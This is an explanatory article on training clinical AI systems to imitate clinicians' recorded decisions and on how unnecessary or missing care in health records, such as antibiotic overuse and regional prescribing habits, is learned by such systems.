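# Training AI on clinicians' behaviour and teaching it to tell sound from unsound medical practice

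## What it means to learn medicine from clinicians' recorded decisions

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can learn to make medical decisions by copying clinicians. Its developers collect past cases that record what a doctor or nurse knew about a patient and what they then did, and train a model to choose the same action when given similar information. Researchers call this imitation learning and the recorded cases demonstrations. They have trained systems on clinicians' records for problems such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), mechanical ventilation and rheumatoid arthritis. But clinicians make mistakes and order tests and treatments that do not help the patient, and a system that only copies clinicians will copy these decisions too.

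### What a health record holds

The usual source of demonstrations is the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's measurements, diagnoses, orders, treatments and notes. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes one large collection. MIMIC-IV covers 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. It holds laboratory results, clinicians' orders (such as an x-ray, a drug or a diet), the doses staff gave, billing codes and, for intensive care patients, bedside readings. It also includes free-text discharge summaries and radiology reports, from which software has removed names and other identifying details.

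Johnson and colleagues warn that such data are sporadic and noisy, because hospitals collect them while giving care and not for research. Some of this noise matters for learning treatment decisions. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) points out that an "action" in a health record may be the order for a drug and not its delivery to the patient. Follow-up can also be short. MIMIC-IV records deaths only up to a year after a patient's last discharge, which is little help in judging a drug whose benefit builds up over ten years.

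### One patient and one drug

Statins lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attack and stroke, but some patients suffer muscle damage or diarrhoea. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) uses the decision whether to prescribe a statin as a running example, and the example is useful for introducing the field's vocabulary.

A clinician sees a 58-year-old man who smokes and has high blood pressure and raised cholesterol. These facts, and anything else in his file, make up his state. The clinician's action is to prescribe a statin or not. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given state. "Prescribe to everyone over 50" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in a patient's file and returns a probability of prescribing, such as 0.85.

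The behaviour policy is the policy that the recorded clinicians were in effect following. Suppose the records contain 100 patients much like this man, and clinicians gave 70 of them a statin. The behaviour policy for his state is then a 0.7 probability of a statin and a 0.3 probability of none. This describes the clinicians as a group and may not match any one of them, since one doctor may prescribe a statin to nearly all such patients and another to fewer than half.

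Treatment often spans several visits. Three months later the man comes back with a new cholesterol reading and perhaps sore legs, and the clinician must decide whether to continue, change or stop the drug. The sequence of states and actions is his trajectory. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) represents the care of rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis as trajectories, adding after each action a reward, which is a number that scores how the patient did. According to the paper, a workable state needs the patient's current measurements, the last treatment and its result, and a simple summary of earlier history.

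### The treatment problem

Weisenthal also gives a formal account of what it would be to make the statin decision well. The treatment problem, as he calls it, is to find the policy with the highest expected utility for the patient:

π* = arg max over π of E_π[U(T, X)]

Here X stands for the patient's characteristics, T for the treatment, π for a policy, and U for utility, a number for how good or bad the results are for the patient. The expectation E is an average over everything that might follow, weighted by probability. For one patient with characteristics x, solving the problem comes down to computing, for each treatment t, the sum

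Σ u · P(u | do(t), x)

over all possible utilities u, and picking the treatment with the largest sum. The notation do(t) means that the probability concerns what happens if the clinician gives treatment t, as a randomised trial would measure it. What tends to happen to patients who in fact received t may be quite different, for instance if the people who go without statins are sicker to begin with.

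To use invented figures, suppose the man has a 12% chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years without a statin and a 9% chance with one, and that the statin carries a 5% chance of lasting muscle pain. He rates a heart attack or stroke at −100 and muscle pain at −10. His expected utility is −12 without the statin and −9 − 0.5 = −9.5 with it, so he should take it. A second patient has the same risks but is a roofer who rates muscle pain at −80. His expected utility with the statin is −9 − 4 = −13, which is worse than −12, so he should go without.

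Clinicians rarely have the numbers for this calculation, and Weisenthal considers the full problem "essentially intractable for most cases". Trials usually estimate a drug's average effect on some outcome across participants. A common shortcut is a guideline that recommends a statin once a patient's risk passes a cutoff such as 10%. One weakness of this shortcut is that a single cutoff doesn't account for what individual patients care about. The roofer's risk is over the cutoff, but he is still better off without the drug.

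### Predicting the clinician, predicting the patient, choosing for the patient

Developers can use the same records to predict what a clinician will do, to predict what will happen to a patient, or to choose what is best for the patient. For the 58-year-old, a model that predicts the clinician's decision gives 0.7, the share of similar patients who got a statin. A model that predicts his health gives a risk of about 10%, since 70% of such patients had a 9% risk on the drug and 30% had a 12% risk without it (assuming the two groups were otherwise alike). Neither number is enough to decide whether he should take a statin, which requires knowing the 9% and 12% risks separately, the chance of side effects, and his own view of how bad each result would be.

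*Better medicine through machine learning* (Saria, Butte and Sheikh, 2018) describes what can go wrong when people use a model of past behaviour to decide what a patient needs. Its example is a hypothetical model trained on past emergency admissions, which depended partly on free beds, the patient's insurance and how insurers paid. Such a model may help a manager plan the number of beds, but it may also wrongly class a sick patient as not needing one. Predicting admissions more accurately would not prevent this error, because the model would reproduce the effect of insurance more faithfully.

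Weisenthal makes a similar point with an imaginary medical community whose clinicians prescribe statins based on cholesterol levels alone. A system that imitates them perfectly will do the same, regardless of the effect on patients' hearts, because imitation training scores a model only on how closely it matches the clinicians, not on utility. He acknowledges that imitation can incorporate evidence when the clinicians acted on it.

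### Appropriate care, overuse and underuse

Health-services researchers judge decisions by a standard that doesn't require the full utility calculation. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) defines a procedure as appropriate when its expected health benefit exceeds its expected negative consequences "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing". Benefits include longer life and relief from pain or anxiety, and negative consequences include death, pain and time lost from work. A panel of experts rates the balance without considering cost.

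Overuse is giving inappropriate care, such as a statin for a healthy 30-year-old with normal cholesterol and hardly any risk to reduce. Underuse is failing to give appropriate care, such as a statin for a man who has had a heart attack and has no reason to avoid the drug. Misuse is choosing an appropriate treatment but having a preventable complication keep the patient from getting its full benefit. For example, a doctor might prescribe an appropriate statin alongside an antibiotic that interacts with it, damaging the patient's muscles. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, traces the three categories to the Institute of Medicine in 1998.

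*Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare* (Hofmann, 2025) defines overuse as care whose potential for harm exceeds its potential for benefit. Under this definition, a scan with a trivial benefit and no harm is not overuse. It still fails the test of Fitch and colleagues, because its benefit does not exceed its harm by enough to make the scan worth doing. Hofmann calls such cases low-value care, a broader term that can also take cost into account.

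Fitch and colleagues measure underuse by a stricter standard than appropriateness. They call a procedure necessary if clinicians must offer it to every patient who fits a certain description. They note that necessity is harder to study because researchers have to find patients who might have benefited from a procedure but didn't receive it. Anyone who trains a model on EHRs has the same difficulty, because the records include orders for unneeded drugs but may have no entry for a needed drug that nobody thought of.

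### Sound decisions that end badly

Whether a decision is appropriate depends on its expected benefit and harm, and a particular patient's outcome can differ from what was expected. A doctor may weigh the 58-year-old's risks and wishes correctly before prescribing a statin, and the patient may still be one of the few who suffer severe muscle damage. The decision would still be sound. A glossary from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, gives the reverse example of a patient with a penicillin allergy who receives penicillin and has no reaction. Giving the drug was a mistake even though the patient was unharmed.

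People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave subjects descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their outcomes, then asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome should have made no difference, but they gave better ratings to decisions that had turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first of these experiments with 692 participants instead of the original 20 and found the same bias.

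Medical training does not prevent people from judging a decision by its outcome. In June 2023, in the experiment reported in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands scored trainees' diagnostic decisions in six written cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave a good or a bad outcome. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 or less means insufficient, decisions averaged 6.26 with the good outcome and 5.25 with the bad one, though the trainee could not have known the outcome when deciding. A developer who wants experts to grade recorded decisions should probably hide the outcomes from them.

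Outcomes are still informative when there are enough of them, though a single outcome is much weaker evidence. If clinicians gave penicillin to a thousand allergic patients, some would react, a few perhaps fatally, and the practice would stand out as bad.

### Why developers copy clinicians anyway

Imitation leaves out utility, but the most successful way to train for utility directly involves experiment. A chess program can play a million games against simulated opponents, because the rules are fixed and losing hurts nobody. To learn about statins by trial and error, a system would have to assign them to patients at random and wait to see who had a heart attack. Weisenthal regards the barrier to such experiments as more ethical than logistical, and it is the reason that clinical trials have strict oversight. A simulator cannot easily replace patients, because their physiology is hard to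 predict and their habits can change, for example if they start or quit smoking.

Often no trial exists, or its results are not detailed enough to cover the range of patients doctors see, but doctors still have to make decisions every day. Records of these decisions are plentiful. Johnson and colleagues mention another database, eICU, with 200,859 stays from 208 American hospitals. Matsson and colleagues view such records as the collective judgement of many practitioners, and they propose using the most common choices in each patient state as the starting point for a treatment policy.

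Departing from usual practice also carries a risk. Zhao observes that the distance between a new policy and the clinicians' policy indicates how much of the new policy is untested. If a system recommends a dose that no doctor in the records ever gave to such a patient, the records contain no results for it, so any estimate of its effect is extrapolation. Matsson and colleagues cite a 2017 sepsis policy that recommended lower doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for severely ill patients than clinicians had given. The lower doses might have been an improvement or an artefact of the data, and the policy's rationale was hard to make out because it was a neural network.

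For these reasons, a model that imitates clinicians is useful even to developers who hope to outperform them. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) trains such a model both as a baseline for comparison and to estimate the behaviour policy, which is needed to evaluate a new policy on old data.

However, the records do not label decisions as sound or unsound. MIMIC-IV has fields for the drug, dose and time of an order, but none for whether the order was appropriate. Among the 100 patients who resembled the 58-year-old, 30 got no statin. Perhaps 10, like the roofer, discussed it with a doctor and reasonably declined, while the other 20 had doctors who never read their cholesterol results. Some of the 70 prescriptions may have gone to people who would have been better off without them. A system that learns to reproduce the 0.7 gives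 all of these decisions the same weight.

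## How a system is trained to copy clinicians

The simplest way to train a system to copy clinicians is behaviour cloning. Developers give a model the patient's state at some moment in the record and train it to predict what the clinician did next.

### From a health record to training examples

A health record is a list of time-stamped entries, which developers have to turn into pairs of states and actions. They start by dividing the record into time steps. For sepsis, Matsson and colleagues take up to 24 hours of measurements from onset, divide them into four-hour steps, and combine the readings within each step. In rheumatoid arthritis, where follow-up visits are months apart, each visit can serve as a step.

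Long time steps can hide the order of events. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at one o'clock, a doctor gives a large dose of fluid at two, and the pressure is back to normal by three. Averaged from noon to four, the pressure looks only slightly low, so the training data show no obvious reason for the fluid.

Next, the developers turn each state into a row of numbers, such as age, temperature and recent test results, and group the actions into a short list. For sepsis, Matsson and colleagues sort doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors into five levels each. Each combination is one action, which makes 25 in total. For arthritis, they group the drugs into eight options. A system trained this way can only recommend actions on its list, so it can't choose between two doses within the same level.

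The developers then fit a model, such as a decision tree or a neural network, that takes in a state and returns a probability for every action. Finally, they decide whether the system will draw an action at random according to those probabilities, always choose the most likely action, or show a clinician the few most likely ones.

### What the training objective rewards

Write π_b for the behaviour policy and π for the model's policy. Training tries to bring π as close as possible to π_b, and the usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a state s it is

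KL(π_b ‖ π) = Σ π_b(a|s) · log[π_b(a|s) / π(a|s)]

where the sum runs over all actions a. The divergence is zero when the policies agree and grows as they move apart. Behaviour cloning minimises its average over the states in the records.

This turns out to be the same as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable. Splitting the logarithm gives

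KL(π_b ‖ π) = Σ π_b(a|s) · log π_b(a|s) − Σ π_b(a|s) · log π(a|s)

The first sum depends only on the clinicians, so training cannot change it. Making the divergence small therefore means making the second sum large. Nobody knows π_b exactly, but the recorded actions are samples from it, so developers can estimate the second sum by averaging over the N recorded decisions:

(1/N) Σ log π(a_i | s_i)

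This is the log-likelihood of the records, divided by N. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, gives the same equivalence. The equivalence depends on putting the behaviour policy first, because swapping the two policies changes the KL divergence.

The formula has no term for the patient's utility. If a sepsis database did not record which patients survived, behaviour cloning would still produce the same policy.

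### Seventy antibiotics in a hundred visits

Consider 100 visits for acute bronchitis, a cough that usually comes from a virus and that antibiotics rarely help. The patients look alike on record, and 70 of the visits end in an antibiotic. A model that gives an antibiotic the probability p has the log-likelihood

70 · log p + 30 · log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is 70/p − 30/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7. So the best-fitting probability is the share of visits in which clinicians prescribed.

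With natural logarithms, the model scores −61 at p = 0.7, −69 at p = 0.5 and −211 at p = 0.05. Prescribing to one patient in twenty might well be better for these patients, but it scores badly in training because it is a very poor fit to what the clinicians did. A policy that never prescribes scores minus infinity, because it assigns zero probability to something clinicians did 70 times.

How the system chooses its output also affects how often it prescribes. A system that samples from the fitted probability prescribes in about 70 visits, although not the same 70 as the clinicians. A system that always takes the most likely action prescribes in all 100. If developers judge the systems by how often they agree with the clinicians, the one that always prescribes looks like the more accurate copy, even though it gives out the most unnecessary antibiotics. It matches the clinicians in 70 visits,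 while sampling matches them in about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). If clinicians had prescribed in only 40 visits, the system that takes the most likely action would have prescribed in none, because it applies the majority's choice to every visit, whether that choice is sound or not.

### Order recommenders

Some early systems suggested orders to hospital doctors. Chen, Podchiyska and Altman (2015), in *OrderRex*, describe a recommender modelled on those that suggest films or products online. They counted how often common items, such as orders, laboratory results and diagnoses, occurred together in a year of hospital stays by more than 18,000 patients. For a newly admitted patient, OrderRex listed the orders that tended to occur with the items already in the patient's record. On average, 38% of its top ten suggestions matched orders that the clinicians placed, compared with 33% for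 a list of the most common orders overall.

This gain is modest and measures only how well OrderRex predicts practice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes clinicians' decisions, taken together, converge on appropriate ones. Later work compared lists learned from different groups of clinicians. In *OrderRex clinical user testing*, Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020) had 43 physicians try a recommender on five simulated cases.

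In *ClinicNet*, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to do the same job using the records of 57,624 Stanford patients. Each of 35 million record entries became a training example. The state was mostly counts of what had happened to the patient in the past day, week, month and at any earlier time. If a patient had received acetaminophen twice, ten days ago, the acetaminophen counts would be 0, 0, 2 and 2. For each of 1,639 possible orders, the network predicted whether a clinician would place it within the next day. They trained the network on entries from before 2011 and tested it on other patients' entries from after 2011, to keep later information out of training.

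ClinicNet's suggestions matched clinicians' orders more often than did those in the hospital's order sets, which are templates that committees write for situations such as admission with pneumonia. ClinicNet had a precision of 0.32, meaning that clinicians placed 32% of the orders it suggested, and a recall of 0.47, meaning that it suggested 47% of the orders they placed. The order sets had almost the same recall, 0.46, but a precision of only 0.15, so they included about as many of the clinicians' orders but made about twice as many suggestions.

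Some of the remaining 68% of its suggestions were surely useless, but others may have been orders that the patient needed and the clinician forgot. ClinicNet also loses recall when it fails to suggest a test that the clinician ordered but shouldn't have. Wang and colleagues say that physicians' decisions are not a true gold standard, and that having experts vet so much data would be largely infeasible.

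Because most possible orders are absent on any given day, ClinicNet's training gives extra weight to the orders that clinicians did place, which raises the probabilities it outputs. In the bronchitis example, doubling the weight of the 70 prescriptions would raise the fitted probability from 0.7 to 140/170, or about 0.82. A clinician who read that number as the share of colleagues who prescribe would overestimate the share.

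Expert vetting is possible on a smaller scale. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) used 2,480 hospital stays in which a patient had become dangerously ill on an ordinary ward. Physicians read each chart, including what happened later, and recorded which treatments were lifesaving. They could include a treatment that the patient died before receiving. The models then predicted the need for ten kinds of treatment, such as antimicrobials, diuretics and transfusions.

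These models learn from reviewers' labels rather than clinicians' orders. Pulick and colleagues argue that without such a review, a model could only "mimic the status quo". They report results as the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who needs the treatment above one who doesn't. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Most of their results fell between 0.7 and 0.9. Comparing these with ClinicNet's overall AUROC of 0.90 wouldn't show which system is better, because ClinicNet predicted what doctors would order and Pulick's models predicted what reviewers thought patients needed.

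### Policies for a whole course of treatment

Other systems copy sequences of decisions. Matsson and colleagues do this with decision trees, which sort patients by a series of questions such as "Is disease activity above this level?" A doctor can follow the questions and see why the tree recommends a drug. Their data cover 1,565 patients with arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis. For arthritis, one tree predicts whether the patient will switch treatment, another predicts the new treatment, and a third predicts the first prescription. Together they predicted doctors' choices with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for both a single tree and a neural network that used the full patient history. Using readable trees therefore didn't reduce accuracy for arthritis, though the neural network was slightly better for sepsis.

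Estimates from old records suggest that always giving the most common treatment for a patient's group would do better than doctors' actual mix of treatments. In arthritis, the estimated gain was 1.8 points on a disease activity scale on which 10 separates low from moderate activity. In sepsis, the figures work out to survival rates of about 87% under this policy and 86% in practice, but the estimate for the policy varied so much between repeated splits of the data that the difference means little. Both estimates also assume that the patient state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the result. Following the majority may remove some individual doctors' errors, but it would not help with bronchitis, where most doctors prescribe an antibiotic.

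*Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues, 2026) used data with no record of what clinicians did, unlike the arthritis records, which at least list the treatments. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a form of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The data came from 78 children in Dallas, whose trajectories lasted 215 hours on average. Each hour's state had 48 values: 23 measurements, the change in each since the previous hour, the type of ECMO, and whether the child was on the machine.

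Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues inferred the missing actions from four variables, assuming that a clinician had caused any large change from one hour to the next. For example, they labelled an hour "increase" if the pressure of oxygen in a child's arteries rose by more than 25 mmHg, and "same" if the change was smaller.

This is a questionable way to identify decisions, because staff control only one of the four variables, the share of oxygen in the gas supplied. The other three are measurements of the child's blood. If a child's lungs recover and the oxygen level rises, the label will be "increase" even though nobody adjusted the machine. If a nurse turns up the oxygen in time to prevent a fall, the labels for the blood measurements may be "same". The models may therefore have learned partly to predict children's physiology. TabPFN, a neural network already trained on many artificial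 tables of data, performed best of the three models the researchers compared, but its advantage was in predicting these inferred labels.

### Information the clinician had and the model lacks

Even if every recorded clinician were excellent, a system trained to copy them could still perform poorly, because the clinicians may have seen things that the record does not contain.

Another 100 patients look alike on record. In 30 of them, the doctor hears crackles in the chest that suggest pneumonia, doesn't write this down, and rightly prescribes an antibiotic. The other 70 rightly get none. The model learns a 0.3 probability of prescribing. If it samples its decisions from that probability, it treats about 9 of the 30 patients who need the drug and 21 of the 70 who don't. If it always takes the most likely action, it treats nobody. More patients of the same kind would only make the estimate of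 0.3 more precise.

Sometimes the missing facts are in the record but not in the state. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) predicted antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive care patients from eight measurements, including temperature and white blood cell count. A decision tree that used only the current measurements had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The paper's own tree, which carries forward a summary of earlier measurements and treatments, reached 0.68. Adding history improved the predictions greatly but left much of the prescribing unexplained. Some of the rest may be due to facts that doctors never entered, and some to doctors treating the same patient differently.

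This makes it hard to interpret a disagreement between a clinician and a model. Pace and colleagues also modelled orders for brain scans among 1,625 people in an Alzheimer's research dataset. In 8.4% of visits, their model predicted a scan with 90% certainty, but the doctor ordered none. They suggest that these visits may point to flaws in care. Some may, but the model's AUROC for scans was only 0.62, and the doctor may have had a good reason that was missing from the model's data, such as the patient's refusal.

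### Errors that build up

A model that acts repeatedly can also drift away from its training data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this problem in robots. A small error takes the robot into a situation that the expert rarely faced, where the model has few examples to go on and makes further errors. Similarly, if a system managing sepsis gives slightly too little fluid for several hours, the patient may reach a blood pressure that good doctors would never have allowed, so their records contain few examples of how to correct it.

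The harm from errors can grow faster than the length of treatment. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, and the patient never gets back on course after the first error. On average, the patient spends about half a step off course in a 10-step treatment and about 37 steps in a 100-step treatment, so a treatment ten times as long leads to about seventy times as much time off course. If the patient instead recovered one step after each error, the averages would be 0.1 steps and 1 step, in proportion to the length of treatment.

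The standard theory behind this worry allows the loss to grow with the square of the number of steps. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that behaviour cloning with the log-likelihood objective can avoid this squared growth if the expert always takes the same action in the same state and the model can represent the expert's policy. Clinicians fit these conditions badly because, as a group, they don't always take the same action, as the 70 antibiotics show. For experts who vary, the paper finds that squared growth is unavoidable in the worst case, although it disappears if mistakes are recoverable.

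Missing information breaks the other condition, since no policy based on the record alone can match a doctor who also listened to the chest. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies learners that cannot observe everything relevant, and finds that the error of behaviour cloning grows strongly with the number of steps. It suggests that the more basic cause may be a model that cannot represent the expert's policy, rather than a shortage of examples. If so, recording more of what doctors observe would help a sepsis system more than collecting more records.

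The standard remedy in robotics is DAgger, short for data aggregation. Researchers run the learned policy, ask an expert for the right action in each state it reaches, add the answers to the training data and train again. In a hospital, running the policy would mean letting a flawed system treat patients. Adversarial imitation learning instead trains the policy to reach the same states as the expert as well as take the same actions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* that it can nearly match an expert on simulated movement tasks of 1,000 steps after a single demonstration, which behaviour cloning cannot do. But its usual form also requires running the policy during training.

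This matters more when a system acts by itself than when it advises a doctor. A recommender such as ClinicNet makes a suggestion and a doctor decides, so the patient's course mostly stays similar to those in the records. A system that adjusted an ECMO machine by itself would make hundreds of decisions in a row. If it had a 1% chance of error each hour, its chance of getting through 215 hours without an error would be about 12%.

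### Rare cases and misleading cues

Even for a single decision, a model needs enough similar patients to learn from. If the records contain three patients of some kind and all three got an antibiotic, the fitted probability of prescribing one is 1, although all three would get one about a third of the time if doctors prescribed antibiotics to 70% of such patients. If the records contain no such patients, a neural network still returns a probability, based on other patients it treats as similar.

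Developers often exclude rare cases. Of 14,914 kinds of order, Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,639 that appeared at least 256 times. These covered more than 90% of all orders, but ClinicNet can never suggest the others, and doctors may be most likely to overlook an unusual order. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues excluded children with congenital heart disease because they need specialised management. That is reasonable for a small study, but the resulting models have no examples of such care to learn from.

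A model can also predict decisions correctly from the wrong evidence. When patients receive the antibiotic vancomycin, doctors often order a test of its level in the blood. A model can use this test to predict the prescription almost perfectly, but doctors order the test because of the prescription. A new patient who hasn't been prescribed anything yet has no such test on file, so the model may miss an infection. Pulick and colleagues left all treatments out of their models' inputs partly for this reason. They warn that including treatments could inflate the measured performance and let current practice influence the predictions.

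Some models have to include past treatment, because a doctor treating arthritis needs to know which drugs a patient has already tried. But a model can then rely on the previous treatment and ignore everything else. When Matsson and colleagues fitted a single decision tree to the arthritis data, previous treatment dominated one whole side of the tree, since patients who do well usually stay on the same drug. In one large group of patients, the chance of a switch was generally below 7%. A model that always continued the current drug would match the doctors' choices in more than 93% of those decisions while missing every switch. If such a system chose the treatments itself, the previous drug would be its own earlier choice, so a bad first prescription would lead it to prescribe the same drug again.

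## How poor practice gets into the medical record

Some decisions in health records were wrong for the patient. How much they distort a system trained to copy them depends on how common they are and whether many doctors make the same mistakes.

### Unneeded drugs and scans

Doctors think that much medical care is unnecessary. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Overtreatment in the United States*, surveyed 2,106 American physicians in early 2014 and asked what share of care in their own specialty was unnecessary. The median answer was 20.6% for care overall, 24.9% for tests, 22.0% for prescriptions and 11.1% for procedures. These are opinions from more than ten years ago, and nobody checked them against patients' charts. About half of the respondents were trainees, and three-quarters worked in academic institutions.

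Antibiotics allow a more direct measurement, because they do nothing for some common illnesses. Ladines-Lim, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriateness of Antibiotic Prescribing in US Emergency Department Visits, 2016–2021*, used a national survey that samples emergency visits and lists up to five diagnosis codes for each. They sorted the codes by whether the condition always, sometimes or never justifies an antibiotic. Of the visits with an antibiotic prescription, 27.6% had no code that could justify it.

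Santiago, Devinney and colleagues (2026), in *Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory illnesses in outpatient settings*, studied 3.5 million visits to New York City clinicians between 2019 and 2022 for conditions such as asthma, influenza and bronchitis. They left out any visit with another diagnosis that might justify an antibiotic, and checked whether the patient obtained one from a pharmacy within three days. Patients did so after 5.1% of all these visits and 25.5% of those for bronchitis or bronchiolitis.

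These percentages have different denominators. The 27.6% is the share of recorded antibiotic prescriptions that look unsound, so it measures how many bad examples of prescribing a dataset may contain. A system would learn to prescribe an antibiotic to a bronchitis patient with a probability of roughly 25.5%. Because this is below half, a system that always took the most likely action would avoid this error, but one that sampled its actions would repeat it.

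Doctors' prescribing habits also change. Powers, McDonald and colleagues (2026) compared American insurance claims from 2019 and 2023. Antibiotic prescribing for conditions that don't need it fell by 32% among adults aged 65 and over and by 30% among younger adults. A system trained only on the 2019 records would learn to prescribe antibiotics for these conditions more often than doctors did in 2023.

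Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 26% of advanced imaging scans were unnecessary or inappropriate. Doctors order some of these scans because they can't see an earlier one held by another hospital. When emergency departments in California and Florida began to exchange records electronically, repeat CT scans fell by 8.7% and repeat chest x-rays by 13.0%. Repeating a scan may be reasonable for a doctor who lacks the first one. But if developers later merge the two hospitals' records, the merged data will include the first scan, and a model trained on that data will learn to order a second one even when the first is available.

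### Lawsuits, payment and lack of time

When Lyu and colleagues asked physicians for the main reasons for overuse, 84.7% chose fear of malpractice claims, 59.0% pressure from patients and 37.4% too little time with patients. The fear of being sued may be greater than the risk, since the paper cites evidence that only 2–3% of patients harmed by negligence go to court. Still, that fear can lead a doctor to order a head scan, which will look the same in the record as one ordered for a worrying symptom unless somebody wrote the symptom down.

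Doctors' survey answers about whether money drives overuse seem inconsistent. Only 9.2% of the American physicians named doctors' financial security as a main reason for overuse, yet 70.8% believed that doctors are more likely to perform unnecessary procedures when they profit from them. German general practitioners' answers also differed between surveys. In *Is it really always only the others who are to blame?*, 13% attributed overuse to economic pressure on doctors. In *Evaluation of the German living guideline*, 91.5% of 626 general practitioners agreed that overuse results from bad financial incentives. Perhaps doctors find it easier to blame a payment system than their colleagues' desire to earn more.

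What doctors do is better evidence than what they say about each other. Lyu and colleagues cite a study which found that urology practices were 29% more likely to prescribe radiation if they could refer patients to radiation treatment in which they had a financial interest. Their patients may also have differed, so the financial interest may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a model trained on records from the practices with a financial interest would learn their higher rate of prescribing radiation.

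The evidence on time pressure is weaker. In New York, patients received unneeded antibiotics after 8.4% of urgent care visits and 6.6% of office visits, and Santiago and colleagues suggest short visits as one cause. But they didn't measure the length of visits, and the rate was only 2.0% in emergency departments, where clinicians are also hurried. Fatigue is even harder to study from health records. Time stamps can show that a doctor made a decision at four in the morning, but the records don't include how tired the doctor was.

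Ordering software can also put tests in the record that doctors gave little thought to. Nautilus' *Why Doctors Test Too Much* reports that some health systems have begun removing low-value tests from their electronic order menus and switching off default orders. While a default is on, a doctor may order a test by leaving a box ticked. Imitation learning treats that test as a choice the doctor made for this patient, and a system trained on the records may keep recommending it after the hospital has switched off the default.

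### Habits that differ between doctors and regions

Doctors do not all treat similar patients the same way, so a model has more than one practice to copy. In New York, the risk of being prescribed an unneeded antibiotic was 2.54 times as high with clinicians aged 65 or over as with those under 35. It was more than twice as high in Staten Island as in Manhattan. Internal medicine physicians prescribed an unneeded antibiotic in 8.0% of visits, and emergency physicians in 3.9%.

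None of these comparisons adjusts for differences between patients. Older doctors may see older patients, for example, and patients aged 65 to 79 were more than twice as likely as children to get an unneeded antibiotic. But some variation remains even within one organisation. Santiago and colleagues cite a study of the Mayo Clinic's sites in three states, where 7% to 27% of visits for similar respiratory illnesses led to inappropriate prescribing, depending on the region.

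Differences in total prescribing are harder to interpret. *Optimal Pediatric Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing* reports that Tennessee's rate of antibiotic prescribing for children was 50% above the national average in 2016. Doctors there may have prescribed more readily, but children may also have had more bacterial infections, and a count of prescriptions can't distinguish between these explanations.

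A model trained on pooled records from several regions learns their average practice, which may not match the practice in any of them. If its inputs include the clinic or the postcode, the model can learn each region's habits separately. It would then recommend more antibiotics in Staten Island than in Manhattan for otherwise similar patients. This would make it agree more often with the doctors in the records, though there is no medical reason to treat the patients differently.

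### Patients who get less care than they need

When nobody orders a drug that a patient needs, the record has no entry for it, but the omission still affects training. ClinicNet, which recommends orders, was trained to predict "no" for every order the doctor didn't place, whether the patient didn't need it or the doctor forgot it. Similarly, a sepsis system that learns from records divided into four-hour steps treats four hours without fluid as a choice to give none.

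People who rarely see a doctor may not be in the training data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and had their health graded by an anaesthetist. Patients with severe disease had laboratory results on about 5 times as many days as those in the healthiest class, and medication orders on about 7 times as many. Developers who keep only patients with plenty of data will therefore favour sicker ones. They will also tend to drop patients who had few tests because nobody followed them up, the group in which one would look for underuse of care.

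Some groups of patients may get less treatment than others who are just as ill. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, cite a 2007 study in which severely ill women were less likely than men to receive life support such as mechanical ventilation. They propose looking for such differences in sepsis care by using imitation learning to train a policy on one group, say men, and applying it to the records of women. For each woman, the policy predicts what the doctors would have done for a man with the same measurements, and the researchers compare this with the treatment she received.

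Jeong and colleagues prepared records of 9,306 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, with hourly measurements and doses of fluid and vasopressors. They also prepared records of 54,594 sepsis patients from a network of 12 New England hospitals. A model trained by behaviour cloning predicted which of 25 dose combinations a patient would receive with an AUROC of 0.83. The paper leaves measuring differences between groups to future work, but it plots average treatment over time. In these plots, women tended to get less vasopressor than men but similar amounts of fluid for most of the period, and treatment patterns also differed between racial groups.

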